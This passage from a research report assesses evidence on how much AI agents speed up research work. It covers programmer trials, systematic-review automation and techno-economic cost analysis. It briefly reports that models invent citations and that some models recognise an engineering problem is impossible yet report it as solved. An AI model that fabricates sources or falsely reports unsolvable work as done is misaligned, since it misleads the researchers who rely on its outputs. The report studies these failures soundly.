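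The average should include tasks the agent failed, even when the researcher gave up on it after an hour and did the task by hand. It should also be calculated from total hours, because averaging the speed-ups of separate tasks can be very misleading. Suppose an agent makes a one-hour task ten times faster and saves no time on a 40-hour task. The average of the two speed-ups is 5.5, but the researcher's total falls only from 41 hours to 40.1.

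### Figures without a measured baseline

Few published figures come from a comparison like this. Randomised trials are the most trustworthy source, because they measure how long the work takes without AI. Users' own estimates come next, since users know the work and how much of the output they had to fix. A language model's estimate from a record of the conversation is less reliable, because the model has less information than the user. Demonstrations by the companies that build the tools are the weakest evidence, because the company usually picks the task, supplies the baseline and benefits from reporting a large saving. A good demonstration can still prove that an agent is able to do a task, but it doesn't establish how much time the agent saves.

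Some companies' figures do not come from any measurement. Jain (2026), in *Bibby AI*, presents a writing platform for researchers and estimates that it saves each of them 7.6 hours a month. Jain, who founded the company, gets this number by multiplying assumed savings by assumed frequencies:

| Task | Assumed minutes without Bibby AI | Assumed minutes with it | Assumed times a month | Minutes saved a month |
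|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find papers and write a paragraph citing them | 25 | 6 | 8 | 152 |
| Convert a Word manuscript to LaTeX, a typesetting format | 90 | 8 | 1 | 82 |
| Reformat a paper for another journal or conference | 180 | 20 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Turn handwritten mathematics into a typeset section | 30 | 4 | 2 | 52 |
| Fix an error that stops the document compiling | 20 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

The savings add up to 456 minutes, or 7.6 hours. The assumptions come from interviews with new users and from breaking the tasks into steps, and Jain says that platform data have not yet confirmed them. The paper still multiplies the result by 5,000 users to get about 38,000 hours a month. If researchers spent ten more minutes per drafted paragraph checking that it described its sources correctly, each user's monthly saving would fall to about 6.3 hours.

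Users' estimates are based on work somebody actually did, but the user still has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, software engineers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as much. Part of the difference is probably extra low-value work that people do because AI makes it quick.

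Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had guessed in the past. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Codreanu and colleagues' figure of nearly seven hours a week also comes from scientists' own estimates.

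A language model can make such estimates for far more tasks than a survey can. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to analyze 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users. For each one, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the work without AI and how long the user had spent with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut that time by about 80%. In the most extreme cases, Claude estimated that users took 11 minutes to develop a school curriculum that would have taken a professional 4.5 hours.

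Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the real time. Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task, yet its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, only slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates. A rank correlation measures only how well the estimates order the tasks from shortest to longest, with 1 meaning a perfect order. If Claude doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but the speed-ups calculated from them would double.

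The method also misses what happens after the conversation ends, such as the time a user may spend checking Claude's answer or starting again if it is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this and says its figures may overstate the savings.

METR (2026) tried the same approach on its own staff, whom it could ask about the results. A language model judged 5,305 records of work that seven employees did with Claude Code in January, and estimated speed-ups of 1.5 to 13 times. When several of the employees estimated their own speed-ups for a few days, every estimate was lower than the model's. One employee reviewed eight pieces of work and would not have done three or four of them without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper limit, and Epoch AI, a research group that made similar estimates with language models,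 also calls its result an upper bound. Estimates like these are more useful for seeing whether savings grow from year to year, provided the method and the mix of tasks stay the same.

### METR's trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known randomised trial, found that AI made programmers slower. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers recorded their screens and reported the hours they spent, including time on revisions that reviewers asked for.

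Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), which is a task speed-up of about 0.84. The programmers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI produced, and most said they had to make major changes to it. They also knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add.

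This result is out of date as a measurement of AI, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the time savings they perceived and the measured result is still relevant, because it concerns how people judge their own speed. The gap may have changed as programmers gained experience with agents, but we can't assume it has disappeared.

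The trial also shows how much an average can hide. Lijo reanalysed the public data and found that AI added 19% to the time for a typical task but 24% to the total hours. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so the data cannot show how often AI helped. Based on these data, AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that with AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the greater problem was that the programmers had become reluctant to work without AI.

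Some refused to take part for that reason, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Leaving out tasks with a tenfold speed-up lowers the measured average considerably. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while their agents ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

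METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the trial found. The programmers left out tasks on which they expected AI to help, which is a good reason to agree. But we can't tell from those omissions how much larger the saving was, because the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong.

One solution is to give everyone the same task and let everyone use AI. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. No one had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. However, the result only compares two models,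 so measuring the speed-up over unaided work would still require someone to do the task without AI.

### How savings grow as models improve

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or without AI. They did tasks from their own professions, such as testing a hypothesis or preparing slides, which took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

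AI made participants both faster and better at the tasks. Across all models, it raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and the base pay participants earned per minute by 81%. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year later that a model came out. If that rate continued for five years, a task would take about two-thirds as long as with the models at the start.

For each year of model progress, time fell by 10.7% on analysis and writing tasks but by only 4.8% on the tasks most like an agent's work, which needed several steps with outside tools such as spreadsheets or email. The 4.8% reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants had only a chatbot with very limited access to tools, so they had to do most of the steps themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about research agents, which can run the code or fill in the spreadsheet on their own.

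An 8% saving per year is much smaller than the eightfold yearly growth in time horizons that double every four months. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of work, but both could be true of the same model. A model that can complete much longer tasks than its predecessor may save little extra time on a 26-minute task if the person still has to read the instructions, explain the problem and check the answer.

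Merali's results also cast doubt on whether checking improves the work. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models working alone earned average grades above 6. People who used those models earned about 4.35, roughly the same as people who used much weaker ones. They made the models' drafts worse even though they could gain a bonus by handing in a good draft unchanged. A trial of research agents should therefore grade the agent's work both before and after people edit it, to find out whether the hours they spend on corrections improve the result.

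## Literature review: how much faster, and at what quality

A systematic review is a literature review whose authors fix the method in advance. They write a question, search for studies, screen what they find, extract the data, appraise each study for bias and synthesise the results. In a meta-analysis, the synthesis is a statistical average of the effects that the studies measured. The fixed method makes a systematic review a good test of a research agent, because every step produces something that people can compare with human work.

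Human baselines for literature reviews differ widely. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) cites about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks for a traditional review, but only 61 person-hours for the most efficient workflow on record. An agent that completed a review in 61 hours would be about 18 times as fast as the traditional team but would only match the most efficient workflow.

### Writing the question and searching

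A language model can propose a review question and draft the protocol, which sets out the method. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has reproduced part of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a 2026 guide that rates AI tools for each step of a review. According to the guide, a model's proposed questions may be incomplete or biased, or may overlap with past reviews, so a person has to check the whole draft.

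A traditional search combines keywords with AND and OR in several databases, and the reviewers record the exact query so that others can repeat it. Agents can write such queries, and they can also search more freely by following up whatever looks promising. RAISE accepts this freer searching only for exploring a topic, not for the formal search. According to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary of RAISE written by the review software company Nested Knowledge, this is because some AI search tools have returned fewer than half of the studies that a traditional search found. The tools also do not always show which sources they searched.

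The "deep research" products have a similar weakness. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (*ReviewPilot*, 2026) point out that these tools write a report without showing which papers they excluded and why, or where each number came from. Even if every citation is correct, the reader can't tell what is missing.

Agents also miss papers they cannot download. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, asked their system whether messages written by language models persuade people better than those written by humans. It included five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis of the same question, but its search missed one of the others and it could not get the full text of the last. Padarha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, could download and match only 27% of the articles in the human reviews they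 used as their standard, so somebody with access to a good library has to fetch the rest.

### Screening 10,000 records

Reviewers screen titles and abstracts first, then the full text of the records that remain, usually with two people deciding independently. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant records that it keeps. Low recall is worse than a high false positive rate, because people can remove an irrelevant study later but may never see a relevant one that the agent discarded.

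Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant. Two people who each spend a minute on every record need 333 hours between them. An agent with 96% recall and a 3% false positive rate keeps 192 of the relevant records and 294 of the 9,800 irrelevant ones. Checking these 486 records takes the two people about 16 hours between them, and the review loses 8 relevant studies.

Screening is now about 20 times faster. If screening used to take a fifth of the review's hours, the whole review took 1,667 hours and now takes about 1,350, a 19% reduction. Faster screening could save at most 20%.

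The 8 lost studies don't necessarily make this comparison unfair, because people miss studies too. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested otto-SR on 32,357 records from five published reviews. It had 96.7% recall and a 2.1% false positive rate, compared with 81.7% and 1.9% for graduate-level researchers. If that result holds elsewhere, the agent in the example would lose fewer studies than the people it replaced.

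Other tests are less favourable. Padarha and colleagues compared language models with epidemiologists at Imperial College London who review research on dangerous pathogens. When one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, screened the abstracts and then the full texts, it kept 81% of the articles that the epidemiologists had included. That share rose to 92% when people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts. It was 89% when the model skipped the abstracts and read every full text, which took 2.3 times as long.

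False positive rates vary even more. In the two-year research programme described in *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, AI screening of titles and abstracts had 89–98% recall and false positive rates of 11–32%. At a 32% false positive rate, the two people in the example would have 3,328 records to check. That would take them 111 hours, so the whole review would be only 13% shorter.

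An agent can raise its recall by keeping more records, but people then have more to read. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their system with general coding agents such as Codex. Judging by the published scores, Codex kept every relevant record at the abstract stage, but people would have had to read 6.5 records for each relevant one. With MetaRigor, they would have had to read only 1.9, but the system missed about 4% of the relevant records. The test was probably very small, since all the systems' scores for finding studies are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 studies.

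A team starting a new review doesn't know what recall an agent will have on its question, so it has to screen a sample by hand. In the example, screening 1,000 random records would take two people 33 hours, and about 20 of the records would be relevant. An agent with 90% recall would find all 20 about 12% of the time, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt. Including this test reduces the saving on the whole review from 19% to about 17%.

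A more cautious method accepts a decision only when three language models agree and leaves the other records to people. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* tested this on six datasets. Requiring full agreement worked better than using one model or taking a majority vote, though it settled fewer records automatically.

### Extracting the data

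Extraction means copying facts from each study into a table, such as how many patients took part and how many died. Researchers have timed people doing this, so the evidence on speed is better than for most other steps.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting data from 63 studies in six reviews that were already under way. In one, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them; in the other, people worked without AI. The assisted data were correct 91% of the time and the human-only data 89%, with major error rates of 2.5% and 2.7%. The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the team found it hard to track time consistently. If the 192 relevant records in the screening example were all separate studies, saving 41 minutes on each would total 131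 hours, or about 8% of the work on that review. The models used, from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now very old, so a current agent might save more.

Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) found a smaller speed-up in a small randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*. Five experienced reviewers in Japan worked through papers on mpox, some with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model and some without. Over 20 tasks, they averaged 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 minutes without it, a speed-up of 1.25 times. All the extracted data were correct either way. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. The trial's design left little room for the model to help, because the model was given only the first 10,000 characters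 of each paper, probably less than half of an average one, and the reviewers still had to assess the paper and propose a clinical action themselves.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction with a customised ChatGPT took less than 14 minutes per study, including human review. That was 22 minutes less than extraction by hand, or about 2.6 times as fast. ChatGPT's part took only 26.6 seconds.

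Accuracy depends on what the agent has to extract. Cao and colleagues report 93.1% for otto-SR and 79.7% for people. Padarha and colleagues tested harder extraction tasks, such as finding estimates of how fast a disease spreads, which one paper may give separately for several age groups and places. They scored five models by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) on a scale from 0 to 1, and none averaged more than 0.67. The models were better at detecting that a paper contained relevant data than at recording the data correctly. They also sometimes mistook a result cited from earlier work for a new finding, which could make a review count the same evidence twice.

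Xue and colleagues later reached an F1 of up to 0.788 on data from the same group of epidemiologists. Their system filled in only five fields, such as whether a paper's computer code was available. They had refined its instructions using scores from the same collection of papers, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new topic.

Some extraction errors are hard to spot because the wrong number does appear in the paper. Xie and colleagues describe how the agent OpenHands, asked to find how many patients died within 90 days in a trial of a stroke treatment, entered the deaths in hospital instead. It recorded that 24% of the treated patients had died, when the correct figure was 38%. Someone who followed a link to the source and checked only that the number was there would miss this mistake. In Xue and colleagues' system, the label "verified" means only that the quoted passage occurs in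 the paper, so a person still has to read the passage and decide whether it answers the question.

### Appraising and combining the studies

Appraisal means judging how far a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, language models' overall judgements of randomised trials matched those in Cochrane reviews 57.5% or 70% of the time, depending on the kind of treatment effect. Xie and colleagues' system matched their reference judgements 62.5% of the time. It recognised 69% of the cases with a high risk of bias, compared with 31% for Codex. Missing one of these cases is serious because reviewers may then rely on a badly flawed trial.

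Cao and colleagues report much better agreement, with a coefficient of 0.98 out of 1 for the tool that Cochrane uses to appraise randomised trials. This coefficient differs from the percentage of identical judgements, so the results are closer than they look. Human reviewers also often disagree about bias, so a model that differs from a published judgement may not be wrong.

A statistics program can average the results of studies, but mistakes in choosing the studies and numbers can change the conclusion. Taherinezhad and colleagues' system calculated that messages from language models were more persuasive by 0.143 standard deviations, while the human meta-analysis had found a difference of 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, but that tolerance is ten times the human estimate. A reader would conclude from the automated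 review that language models have a small advantage, and from the human one that there is hardly any difference. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because the system included a study that appeared after the human search had ended. But it also included a study that measured which messages people preferred rather than how persuasive they were.

Xie and colleagues ran the most recent test of several steps together. Their system started from studies that people had already selected for seven reviews, extracted the data, appraised the evidence and wrote a report. The reports contained 72% of the 2,133 facts in the reference set, and about 17% of the facts they reported were wrong. The system still did better than the three others in the test. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that writing lagged behind screening in the two liver-disease topics they studied in *Closing the screening gap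 but not the writing gap*.

Older scores are lower. *PaperArena* (October 2025) tests agents on questions that require them to use tools and reason across several papers. It reported an average accuracy of 39%, and 18% on the hard questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

### Two days against twelve work-years

The largest speed-ups usually come from comparing a machine's running time with people's working time. In the first version of their abstract, Cao and colleagues reported that otto-SR had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 work-years. Their revised abstract omits this comparison and explains that two people reviewed all the discrepancies, so the updates also took people's time.

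The quality of those 12 updates may matter more than the speed, because an agent that finds evidence people missed can be worth using even if it saves no time. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After people had verified the data, the new meta-analyses showed statistically significant effects in two reviews that had not had them, and one effect in a third review was no longer significant.

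Padarha and colleagues report that their workflow took 20 machine hours per pathogen, against an estimated 385 hours of human labour. They say this 19-fold difference does not show that a model can replace experts, and they call for studies that directly measure the benefit to people. If an epidemiologist needed 100 hours to set up the workflow and correct its output, human labour would fall by a factor of 3.85.

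*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports that AI took about 10 hours, while two human reviewers who each did all the work took 116 hours in total. AI's average accuracy was 92%, and the paper recommends that a person verify its answers. If verification took as long as one reviewer's original work, 58 hours, the speed-up would be 2. Nested Knowledge advertises that its software saves about 85% of the time, citing an evaluation that it describes as independent. That would be a speed-up of between 6 and 7, well above what the timed extraction studies found.

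### Invented and misused citations

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, models invented between 20% and 91% of their citations, depending on the model and the date, according to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Authors remove many invented citations before publication, so the rate in finished papers is far lower, but it is rising.

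Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even before language models came into wide use, some references could not be matched to a real title, often because of formatting problems, so they counted only the increase since then. They estimate that by August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, were invented. The rate was 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate that the four archives they studied took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of these appeared in small numbers among real references in otherwise ordinary papers.

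A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues also found a steep increase in fabricated references, but far fewer of them than Zhao and colleagues did. According to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), one biomedical paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out at about one invented reference for every seven papers. Much of the gap is probably because the Lancet team counted specific references it identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole rise in unmatched titles to language models.

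Conference proceedings show the same trend. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented citation at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. Reviewers and editors often miss invented references. When Zhao and colleagues compared biology preprints with their published journal versions, 85% of the invented references were still there.

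None of these counts include misused citations, where the cited paper is real but does not support the claim. Looking up a title cannot reveal these errors, so someone has to open the paper and read the relevant passage. At five minutes each, checking 200 citations takes about 17 hours. Models may also influence which real papers researchers cite. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, even the valid references were skewed towards already prominent authors.

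### What review organisations allow

Cochrane and three similar organisations published joint rules in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025). Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. People must oversee it, and the authors must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement.

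The RAISE guide is more specific. The table combines the part of the guide that Cochrane reproduced with a summary of the rest by the company Nested Knowledge, which describes the summary as its own interpretation.

| Step | What RAISE allows language models and agents to do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question and protocol | Suggest questions and draft the text | Read and correct the whole draft |
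| Search | Explore the topic and look for studies that the formal search missed | Run and record the formal search |
| Screening | Screen records, if a test within the review shows that they do it well enough | Run the test and judge the result |
| Data extraction | Extract data | Look for invented or missing data, and test the tool on the new topic |
| Appraisal | Supplement human appraisal | Appraise the studies, and test the tool within the review |
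| Synthesis | Write code for the statistics, but not combine results across studies | Decide which studies belong together and check the code |

These rules still allow the large savings in screening, provided review authors test the agent first. They allow much less saving in appraisal and synthesis, where people have to keep doing the work. Under Cochrane's June 2026 advice, authors must also disclose and briefly justify even a use that RAISE rates as acceptable. For a use that needs human verification, they must describe how people verified the output.

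Cochrane is now comparing two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with the traditional method of two human reviewers. It chose the tools from 48 submissions, and its announcement describes a test on about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Gerald Gartlehner, who also led the extraction study in six live reviews, is leading the comparison. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

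## Techno-economic analysis: how much faster, and how reliable

A techno-economic analysis estimates what a technology would cost to build and run, and what price its product would need to be profitable. Researchers use it to decide whether a new reaction or material is worth developing before anyone spends money on a plant. *Techno-Economic Analysis at ARPA-E* (Monteiro, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a presentation from a US government agency that funds energy research, divides the analysis into a technical assessment, an economic analysis and a financial model. Researchers have tested agents on several steps of this work, but there is hardly any evidence about complete analyses.

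### From a process to a price

The analyst first designs the process by choosing the reactions, the equipment and the order in which materials pass through it. The diagram of this design is called a flowsheet. For a plant that makes methanol from natural gas, the analyst must choose the reactor's pressure and how much unreacted gas to send back through it. This is mostly judgement, because many designs would work and they differ in cost and safety.

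The analyst next uses mass and energy balances to calculate how much material and heat flow through each pipe, since whatever enters a steadily running plant must also leave it. A program called a process simulator solves the equations, and the simulation converges when the program finds flows that satisfy them all. The analyst still has to look up the properties of the chemicals and judge which equations describe them well enough.

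The flows determine how large each reactor, pump and heat exchanger has to be. The analyst looks up what similar equipment costs and adjusts the price for size. A common rule is to multiply the known price by the ratio of the sizes raised to the power of 0.6, so a vessel twice as large costs about 1.5 times as much. The capital cost also includes installation and a contingency, set by judgement, for anything the estimate has missed.

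Operating cost covers raw materials, energy, labour and maintenance. The analyst takes most of the quantities from the balances and looks up the prices, but somebody has to judge what those prices will be over the life of the plant. Discounting converts future costs and revenues into their value today. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 now. Choosing the rate requires judging risk, and the rest is arithmetic. The break-even price is the price at which discounted revenue equals discounted costs. In sensitivity tests, the analyst changes one assumption at a time and recalculates this price. The recalculation is easy, but the analyst has to know which assumptions are doubtful.

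Ordinary software already does much of the arithmetic. The process simulator DWSIM, for example, can estimate equipment costs from a solved flowsheet, add installation and contingency, and calculate measures of profit. A fair baseline for an agent is therefore an engineer who uses such software.

### What a 30% error does

Suppose a plant costs $100 million to build, lasts 20 years, costs $20 million a year to run and makes 50,000 tonnes of product a year. The capital cost can be converted into equal yearly payments over n years at a discount rate r:

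yearly capital charge = capital cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At 10% over 20 years, the charge is 11.75% of the capital cost, or $11.75 million a year. Adding the $20 million of running costs and dividing by 50,000 tonnes gives a break-even price of about $635 a tonne. This calculation ignores tax and assumes the plant reaches full output immediately.

Now suppose that an agent produced the $100 million estimate and the plant really costs $130 million, or 30% more. The break-even price rises by only 11%, to about $705 a tonne, because capital accounts for just 37% of the yearly cost. But if the product sells for $680 a tonne, the plant would look worth building under the agent's estimate, even though it would earn $25 a tonne too little to give investors the return they wanted.

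Errors of 30% in other inputs can do less damage or much more:

| Input that was wrong | Value in the analysis | True value | True break-even price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant life | 20 years | 14 years | $671 |
| Discount rate | 10% | 13% | $685 |
| Capital cost | $100 million | $130 million | $705 |
| Running cost | $20 million a year | $26 million a year | $755 |
| Output, with all costs unchanged | 50,000 tonnes a year | 35,000 tonnes a year | $907 |

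The largest error comes from the first steps of the analysis. If the agent chooses a reactor model that overestimates the yield, the estimated price will be far too low even if every later calculation is correct.

Human engineers' early estimates of capital cost are also often wrong by 30% or more, especially for types of plant that few companies have built. An agent doesn't have to be exact to be useful, but its users need to know how its errors compare with an engineer's.

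### Setting up the simulation

The clearest timing comparison covers only setting up the simulation. Tian, Du and colleagues built a system of four agents that turns a written description of a process into a working simulation (*From Text to Simulation*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI). One agent interprets the request, one chooses and connects the equipment, one sets temperatures and pressures, and one assesses the result. The system can return to a failed simulation and change its settings, because a failed design may be close to a good one.

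Three doctoral students in chemical engineering took an average of about 2.3 hours (8,302 seconds) to produce a design by hand. The agents took about 15 minutes (913 seconds), or 89.0% less time. All the students' designs converged, compared with 80.3% of the agents'. The best rival system reached 49.2%, so the 31.1% improvement Tian and colleagues report is in percentage points.

The 89.0% reduction would make the agents nine times as fast, but it compares their running time with people's working time and ignores failures. If an engineer had to redo every failed design by hand, that would take 27 minutes per design, averaged over all designs. The speed-up would then be at most about 5 times, even if nobody spent time instructing the agents or checking their work. With 15 minutes for instructions and checks, it would be 3.3 times. The agents probably failed more often on harder designs, which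 take people longer to redo, so even 3.3 may be too high for that system. However, the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably fail less often.

The speed-up for a whole analysis would be smaller. If a preliminary analysis takes 160 hours, 40 of them on the simulation, making the simulation 3.3 times faster would reduce the total to about 132 hours, making the analysis about 1.2 times faster.

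A simulation that converges can also describe an uneconomic plant. When Tian and colleagues asked for a process to separate benzene from toluene, a rival agent system produced a working flowsheet that could not recycle off-specification product. Their own system included recycling, which made a large difference to the economics. Its evaluation agent rated the economic feasibility of the system's designs at 85.8 and the students' designs at 87.2, but these ratings are not cost estimates, and the paper does not compare them with the cost of any real plant.

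Other systems also stop at the simulation. *Sketch2Simulation* starts from drawings of a process, while *Text-to-flowsheet* (Laub, Bosetti and Bardow, 2026) starts from written descriptions. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) notes that Laub and colleagues compared their system with flowsheets from 50 experts. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) reports that its agent oversimplified some problems and made minor calculation errors, so an expert still had to supervise it. More worryingly, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models can recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. In a cost analysis, an agent that did this could estimate the costs of a plant that cannot work.

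### Searching for a cheaper design

Once a simulation works, an agent can change the design to reduce its cost. *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (2025) tested agents that adjusted settings such as furnace temperature. The agents finished in under 20 minutes, a reported 31-fold speed-up over a grid search, which tries combinations of settings at regular intervals and took 10.5 hours. They needed 26 steps to optimise the yield, compared with 81 for IPOPT, a standard optimisation program.

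Neither comparison measures human time. An engineer can leave a grid search running overnight, so replacing the search with an agent might save almost no working hours. The agent would matter more if the engineer had to run dozens of searches, or if each simulation took so long that a full search was impractical.

*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) tested an agent on a problem of this second kind. The agent chooses among eight energy technologies for a building and sizes each one. Every candidate design requires simulating a whole year, and a program uses the results to calculate the net present cost, which is the discounted total of all costs over 25 years. The agent reads the results so far, writes down its reasons for the next change and edits the design. A separate program keeps the change if it lowers the cost and reverses it if it doesn't.

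The agent ran ten times with each of three Claude models. It came within 1% of the best design after a median of 18 to 27.5 simulations, depending on the model. The only conventional method that came as close needed a median of 192. The agent therefore used about a tenth to a seventh as many simulations, which could save a lot of computing time with a slow simulator. Its best design cost €3.53 million over 25 years, only about €8,000 (0.23%) less than the best design from that conventional method.

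People set the cost model and prices before the agent started. If they had assumed batteries were much cheaper than they are, the agent would still have been faster, but it would have found the best design for the wrong prices. Buonanno and colleagues also say their test does not show that the agent is better than an exact solver, which can guarantee the best answer when engineers can express the whole problem in a suitable mathematical form.

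### Finding prices and building cost models

An agent needs some knowledge of chemistry to work out what a reaction costs. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tested agents on 1,427 reactions, using a fixed database of 230,775 quotes from suppliers. For each reaction, an agent had to identify the chemicals, calculate how much of each it needed, choose packs of suitable size and purity, and work out the cost per gram of product. A program then compared the agent's answer with the exact cost.

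The best model came within 25% of the correct cost on 50.6% of the reactions, worse than the human reference. No model came within 10% on more than 37.0%. Some agents kept searching for quotes until they ran out of steps, and others chose packs that broke the purchasing rules. Ambiguous names also caused trouble. For example, chemists use "TEA" for both triethylamine and triethanolamine, which have different prices. Models trained for chemistry were good at listing the right ingredients, but their cost estimates were almost never close.

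Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so agents can probably do better now. The prices were also for small laboratory packs, while a company planning a plant would negotiate a price for thousands of tonnes. Errors of this size would still matter. If raw materials made up $12 million of the example plant's running costs, a 25% error in their price would change the break-even price by $60 a tonne.

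Evalueserve's *70% Faster Cost Models Using Agentic AI for Chemicals Company* describes a larger part of the analysis, but it is a vendor's account of its own service. Evalueserve, a research and analytics company, says that a maker of specialty chemicals used to need 29 days to build a cost model and now needs 8 or 9. It gives these figures for the individual steps:

| Step | Days before | Days with AI |
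|---|---|---|
| Desk research | 8 | 1–2 |
| Calculations and analysis | 9 | 3 |
| Data modelling and dashboards | 2 | Under 0.5 |
| Documentation and testing | 2 | Under 0.5 |
| Consulting outside experts | 3 | Not stated; people still do it |
| Feasibility assessment, feedback and coordination | About 5 (the remainder) | Not stated |

The savings in the table add up to 15 to 17 days, which would leave 12 to 14. To reach 8 or 9 days, the company would also have had to cut most of the time spent on experts, feedback and coordination, and Evalueserve doesn't explain how it did that. The speed-up would be 2.2-fold at 13 days and 3.4-fold at 8.5. Evalueserve doesn't specify whether these are working days or calendar days. It says automation reduced copying and unit errors, but gives no error rate and no comparison with models that people built.

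Even so, the pattern is plausible. The largest reported savings are in collecting information and filling in spreadsheets, while people still asked specialists whether the estimates made sense.

### Deciding what is worth recovering

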